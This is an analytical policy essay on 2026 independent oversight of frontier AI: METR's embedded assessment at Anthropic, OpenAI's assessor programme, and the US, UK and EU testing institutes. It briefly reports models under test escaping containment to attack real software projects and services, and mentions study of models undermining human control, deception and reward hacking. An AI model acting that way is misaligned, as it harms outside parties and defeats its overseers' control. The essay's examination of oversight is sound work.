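Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and publish their reasoning about it. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be experts who own no shares in the company and do not depend on it.

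It named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. The danger of publishing details about biological weapons justifies some limits on what SecureBio publishes, but it does not justify giving an evaluator less access. These limits also mean that the public will probably learn more about automated AI research, where METR does most of its work, than about biological risks, where the possible harm is at least as great.

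### METR's assessment of 5 November

The first large result came from the team that had started in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data.

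The team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, forecasts for a future model, and surveys of employees. This was more than METR had expected, though Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear criteria for success. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

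The public part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. METR placed each model on a timeline and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day when most employees got access. If the score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterward, for example, progress on this measure became 1.9 times as fast.

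| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. It accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other developers' models.

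Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that adding unreleased internal models to the chart rules out one explanation a reader could argue for from public models alone, that one unusually strong model had caused a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Adding the internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in one of Anthropic's own recent model reports, to 1.9.

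METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

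In informal polls on the company's messaging system, the average estimate among staff was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave that estimate little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the result may be useless.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, which may be the most important one for anyone deciding how urgently to act.

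METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but METR said they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have reached a different figure from the same material.

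Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster.

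This concern is reasonable for both commercial and safety reasons. If rapid automated research is dangerous, a public guide to it would add to the danger. But almost any good evidence about why a company's research is speeding up would also interest its competitors, so the exception covers most of the content of such an assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would not have prevented the redactions either, because they allow a developer to protect trade secrets.

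A second reader with no commercial interest could reduce the problem by reading the full report, without publishing any of it. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts that it required redactions, but he wants Congress to see the full report. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which shows what an outside evaluator can add even when the developer has not lied. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

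The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

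Anthropic's sentence was defensible, since its estimate of 1.97 was below 2 and the company suspected that the estimate was too high. But a reader would have assumed a comfortable margin, perhaps a figure of 1.5, and would not have guessed that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly already be above 2.

A doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and crossing that threshold can trigger a full outside review. Anthropic was therefore judging a borderline number that affected whether it had to undergo that review.

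Anthropic and METR also measured the factor of two differently. Anthropic compared its speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the present with an earlier period and includes every cause. If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8, which is still "not yet" two. But the policy's test, as Anthropic worded it, applies to the total speed and requires only that automation be a plausible cause. On that reading, METR's October estimate suggests that Anthropic had reached the threshold or was very close to it.

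Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed". METR's formal verdict was more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had passed the company's early warning threshold.

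At least 200 Anthropic employees could read the private version in August. METR made the difference public on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the press reported Anthropic's statement. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly half a year. An embedded evaluator that publishes once a quarter can correct the record, but the company may have moved on to stronger models by then.

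### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It gives each of four organisations a defined task:

| Organisation | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that its own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in outline |
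| Transluce, a non-profit AI research group | Review the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Monitor and debug training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring records. Each assessor's access depends on its task. Apollo will examine the four claims about subversion that it published in September, starting with whether training rewarded such behaviour. The access is a gain because that question cannot be answered by testing a finished model.

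Transluce's task is the closest to an assessor's under IEC 61508, because Transluce judges whether OpenAI's tests are good enough. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing what its developers wanted. Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's task is much closer to a contractor's. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but most auditors never receive such an offer from a client.

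The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A delay gives the company time to fix a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it could also mean that a finding is published only after the model is released.

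OpenAI also restricts what assessors may publish from conversations with its staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor during part of a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the fact. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but may not publish what the engineer said.

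The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of public reports. But it weakens the evidence most when an assessor needs people to explain what the records leave out, such as why a manager rejected a test. A request for confirmation may also reveal who spoke to the assessor, and OpenAI had recently dismissed a researcher who says he was dismissed because of his contact with METR.

### Employee-level access in practice

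Critics mainly argued that the programme fell short of Altman's promise of "employee level" access. It appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, and credits OpenAI for acting voluntarily. But he concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

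OpenAI says the programme fulfils its commitments under the Accord and is a first phase. Mowshowitz finds the first claim plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's promise, and he takes the omission as a sign of retreat. He hopes that he is wrong and that the pilot will lead to something broader.

The kind of access an assessor has affects what it can discover. An employee who sees something odd in one training run can look at another. At OpenAI, METR can follow its own priorities only within the run that the agreement covers, so it would have no right to examine a smaller run even if the worst behaviour occurred there.

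Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential, and Apollo soon used that right. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them. Researchers from a group called Nightingale also said Apollo might not reach a definite finding.

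This openness keeps readers from mistaking an incomplete search for a clean result. It does less to reduce the risks from the models, because OpenAI can continue to train and release them whether Apollo finds nothing or cannot reach a conclusion.

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff with resident bank examiners, and Amodei also cites banking as a precedent in his essay. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, because examiners at the largest American banks have long worked alongside bank employees, read internal records and followed decisions as managers make them, instead of reconstructing them once a year.

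METR's legal position is very different from a bank examiner's. Bank examiners work for public agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The law entitles them to a bank's records, and a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination. If they find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it, impose fines and remove managers. METR has an agreement with Anthropic, which selected it and can refuse its requests. METR is not publicly known to have any power to delay a model.

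This is Gyges's main objection to the arrangement, and he calls the comparison a "malicious lie". He overstates his case. He suggests that bank regulators themselves send people to prison, which they do not, and nothing he cites shows that Amodei meant to deceive. Amodei described the examiners as a precedent for embedding people, which they are. But a reader who knows that bank examiners have legal authority could easily assume that METR has some too.

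METR has one advantage over the examiners, which is that its main conclusions are public. The examiners' reports are confidential, and even the bank may not normally publish them. Examiners also may not use the legal powers they have. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough.

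### METR's size, money and right to stay

Gyges wrote in mid-September, before Anthropic published its terms. He objects to METR's size as well as its social ties to AI companies. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so he doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic does, let alone check it.

The November assessment is a partial answer to him. A team equivalent to two and a half people found an important difference between Anthropic's public and private statements in under three months. But the team studied only one question and did not test the unreleased models. Examining Anthropic's safeguards, security and training in the same depth would take several more teams. METR could pay for some of them with its recent funding, if it can find the people.

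Gyges also argues that METR depends on Anthropic financially. METR's free access to Anthropic's models is worth money, since access is the main product Anthropic sells. He traces a less direct connection through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes he cannot prove it.

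METR discloses its free use of models, and its November reports are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, because it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. But the reports are not a hard test of its independence. Amodei had argued two months earlier that AI was speeding up AI research, so a finding of rapid acceleration supported his case for slowing the industry down. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak for a model already earning money would be a much harder test.

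The November reports do not address the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges points out that a company cannot opt out of oversight that the law requires, and that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond publication. Anthropic's public commitment makes withdrawal embarrassing but does not prevent it. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would help with evaluators' financial ties to developers, but only a legal right of access would stop a developer from removing them.

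## 2026: whether government testing institutes are independent and have the power to act

METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. A government can pay its own assessors and pass a law entitling them to enter a company without its consent. But governments have their own interests, because they want their country's AI industry to succeed, use AI for defence and spying, and may prefer to keep bad news quiet. A government institute can therefore be independent of developers but still depend heavily on politicians.

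### Testing under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary process for US agencies to measure, before release, how good new models are at cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the steps. National security officials write a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the agencies ask its developer for up to 30 days' access. The developer can then release the model early to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

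Thirty days is long enough for serious work, and about twice as long as the British institute's standard test needed in 2024. The main limitation is that the tests measure only offensive hacking (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). They would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The American institute can still look for biological dangers under its older voluntary agreements with developers.

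A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework for these tests but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration does not appear to have published the text since, and the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model.

Some secrecy is justified. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and published test questions might help attackers. But the agencies could publish their general criteria, how many models they tested and what happened to those models without revealing the questions.

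### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, has the authority to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake.

Suppose the threshold is 40 out of 100 hacking tasks and a model solves 41. The director concludes that two of the solved tasks were badly designed and excludes them, so the score falls to 39 and the model is no longer covered. The decision might be correct, but no outsider could examine the two tasks or ask whether the director would have excluded them if the model had scored 60.

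Frontier developers also write their own thresholds and judge their own results, but their conflict of interest is commercial. The NSA earns nothing when a model goes on sale, but it breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it has a use for a model that hacks well.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for money. They would provide a second technical opinion. But the Defense Department would choose the centres, and it also contains the NSA, so the centres would be much less independent of the government than of the developers.

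*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, distinguishes government access to a model from access for independent evaluators to test whether it is safe and secure. The order deals with government access. Officials could use that access to learn what a model can do to American networks, and to fix those networks, without judging whether the developer's safety evidence is good enough.

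### Informal influence over releases

Testing under the order is voluntary. In July, however, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

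Developers may therefore treat a White House request as something close to an order, which gives the government more power than the text suggests. But this power is a poor substitute for a certifying authority's. When the FAA refuses to certify an aeroplane, it must cite a published requirement that the aeroplane fails to meet. The White House can make a private request without citing any requirement, and the public cannot tell whether a test result, a diplomatic concern or a commercial favour prompted it. The White House can also drop the request at any time.

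### The American institute and the White House

The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department and takes part in the government's testing of AI models before release. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

Its leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported on 8 November (carried by ABC News). His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute, NIST, is now also acting director. By comparison, the head of the FAA is appointed for five years, which gives at least some protection when the White House dislikes a decision.

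In the same article, two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from the news site The Information in October. According to that account, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the institute.

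The two reports rely on different anonymous sources and agree that the White House was taking closer control. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on the risks.

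Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Neither report contains an example of this. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. They have a point, because a warning is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it.

The informality is harder to defend. Under the IEEE standard, managerially independent checkers report their findings without needing anyone's approval first. If staff answer formally to the Commerce Department and informally to the White House, it is unclear who may see a draft finding, who may ask for changes, and whether anyone would record the request.

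Publication would help expose such interference, but the institute has also stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August. In 2024, the institute published detailed scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so outsiders could criticise its methods and notice its mistakes. Without similar reports, outsiders cannot tell whether it is finding serious problems or how thoroughly it is looking for them.

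The institute might also have been the natural body to check whether companies keep the promises they made in September, when Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

### Seventeen days without new American models

Britain's AI Security Institute has a much larger budget and a longer public record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Other governments' institutes, including the American one, use its testing software, Inspect. But the British institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

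On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure the models were secure before they went to partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies", appears in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

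Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest generation of models after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

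The security argument has some force. If a new model can find unknown flaws in government networks, officials will want to repair them before many people can use the model. But giving access to a small group of testers who work for a close ally is much less dangerous than releasing the model publicly, and those testers might have found flaws that the Americans missed.

Access returned after 17 days, which is more than half the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. An interruption of that length at the wrong moment could leave British testers with time only for automated tests.

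The episode also showed that, however large the institute's budget, British testers need the developer's consent and, in practice, the American government's tolerance. A developer that would rather avoid a British test can now cite the American government's wishes, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether that is the real reason.

### When the test itself is dangerous

In July 2026, during one of the British institute's cybersecurity tests, an Anthropic model with internet access acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

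Other testers have had similar failures. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in a third case, a mistake by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. A developer, a private contractor and a government institute have all failed to contain a model under test, so an assessor's independence does not protect against this kind of accident.

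Testing a model with its safeguards switched off is more informative but also more dangerous. Engineers who assess a reactor's shutdown system face a similar problem, and they test it without letting a fully loaded reactor overheat. Assessors of frontier models need a sealed test environment, someone monitoring the test as it runs, and a way to stop the model quickly.

Somebody outside the testing team should check the containment arrangements before the test begins. A government tester that designs its own containment and judges it sufficient is assessing itself, as developers do when they assess their own models. The institute also examined its own work when it investigated the July incident, though it published its findings, which is more openness than many organisations show after an accident.

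### "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November, a House of Commons committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a developer reach different conclusions about safety.

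The committee sees three separate gaps: no legal powers to obtain models, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to stop a release. One law might not close them all. Suppose Parliament gives the institute a right to test every frontier model before its release in Britain. The testers find that a simple trick gets past a model's refusals to help with cyberattacks. The developer replies that a separate monitoring system would catch anyone who tried it.

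The right of access allowed the institute to find the weakness. But the testers received only the model, not the monitoring system, so they cannot check the developer's answer. To do that, they or another assessor would need the right to examine the safety claim itself, including the right to inspect the monitoring records and question the staff who run the system. Even if they found that the monitoring was weak, the developer could still release the model on Friday unless someone had the power to stop it.

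Another of the ten gaps is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The committee says a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately make these decisions. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar argument about technologists who set their own limits. A power to stop unsafe models is also hard to use fairly without a definition of "unsafe".

British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that most companies building the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then delay its launch there. It would be much harder to use such a law to inspect a model used only by the developer's staff in California.

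Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access. The institute could set the requirements for private firms that assess AI for critical infrastructure, and Britain's national accreditation service could then certify firms that met them. This would spread the institute's expertise and give it useful work when a developer refuses to cooperate. But it would not address the committee's main concern, because a certified private assessor would have no more right than the institute to see an unreleased model.

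### The letter to the Prime Minister and his reply

The institute's two directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The letter became public the next day, when Burnham read parts of it to a committee of senior MPs. In those parts, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it.

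Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He said the independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, pointed out that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence and asked whether developers would accept these principles. Burnham answered that people in the industry had told him someone needed to intervene.

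Burnham's government did not give the institute new powers. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The government has put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI, although the money also has to pay for cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

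Ministers have moved closer to legislation during the year without committing themselves to compulsory testing:

- On 8 July, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, eWeek reports.
- On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration.
- On 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The measures he announced that day included looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

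The AI Security Institute has not asked for compulsory powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), also published on 12 October, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. This is understandable for a research body that relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests, but it also suggests that such reliance can limit what an assessor asks for, even when the companies pay it nothing.

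The letter is better, though not strong, evidence of the institute's independence from politicians. The institute is part of the government, and ministers set its budget and changed its name and priorities in 2025. Its directors gave the Prime Minister an alarming assessment and he published it, which compares well with the American institute's silence. But he had already promised to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda, and the warning supported that plan. A letter criticising the government for leaving testing voluntary would have been stronger evidence.

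### What the EU AI Office can demand

European Union law goes further by letting the AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw it. The office can begin an evaluation after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, for example. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code. Refusal can lead to a fine, so the AI Office, unlike the British institute, does not depend on developers' goodwill.

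However, a developer does not need the office's approval to release a model. The product therefore usually goes on sale before the authority intervenes, which is the reverse of the order in aviation. Withdrawing a model also works badly if anyone can download its weights, because copies will remain on private computers.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also handles Europe's trade relations with the United States. A decision to restrict an American model could easily cause a trade dispute, and the officials who made the decision would work for the politicians responsible for settling that dispute. The office also buys some of its expertise from outside organizations, including METR, so its independence in a particular case would depend partly on whom it hired.

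### The three bodies compared

The first five rows follow the five questions for any assessor, and the last row covers independence from politicians.

| Question | American institute and Order 14409 | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The US government | The British government | The European Commission, which may appoint outside experts |
| Who pays? | Congress, up to $10 million a year for the institute | The British government, £66 million a year before recent increases | The EU |
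| What may the assessor see? | What developers agree to share, for up to 30 days under the order | What developers agree to share | Documents and the model itself, by legal demand |
| Who controls publication? | The administration; the order's tests are classified and the institute has stopped publishing reports | The institute, which withholds commercial and security secrets | The Commission, under confidentiality rules |
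| What follows from a bad finding? | No formal power to stop a release, but the White House makes informal requests | Advice to the developer | An order to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, with possible fines |
| How separate is it from politicians? | Staff reportedly answer informally to the White House | Part of the government, though it has published a serious warning | Part of the Commission |

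All three bodies are more financially independent than an assessor paid by its client, because none loses a contract if it embarrasses Anthropic or OpenAI. The British institute also has enough skilled staff to find weaknesses that developers missed, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. These are substantial advantages, because few assessors in this field are both skilled and financially independent of developers.

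The British and American institutes have no legal right to see a model and no legal power to delay its release, so the developer makes the final judgement. Outsiders also cannot have much confidence in the American institute's independence from the White House until its director has job security, its reporting line is set out in writing and it resumes publishing its results.

If either institute gained stronger powers, its political independence would matter more. A minister has little reason to interfere with advice that a company may ignore, but would have a strong reason to pressure an official who could stop a leading domestic company from releasing its best product. Aviation authorities partly address this risk by judging aircraft against published requirements, which makes unexplained exceptions easier to notice. No government has yet published comparable requirements for frontier models.
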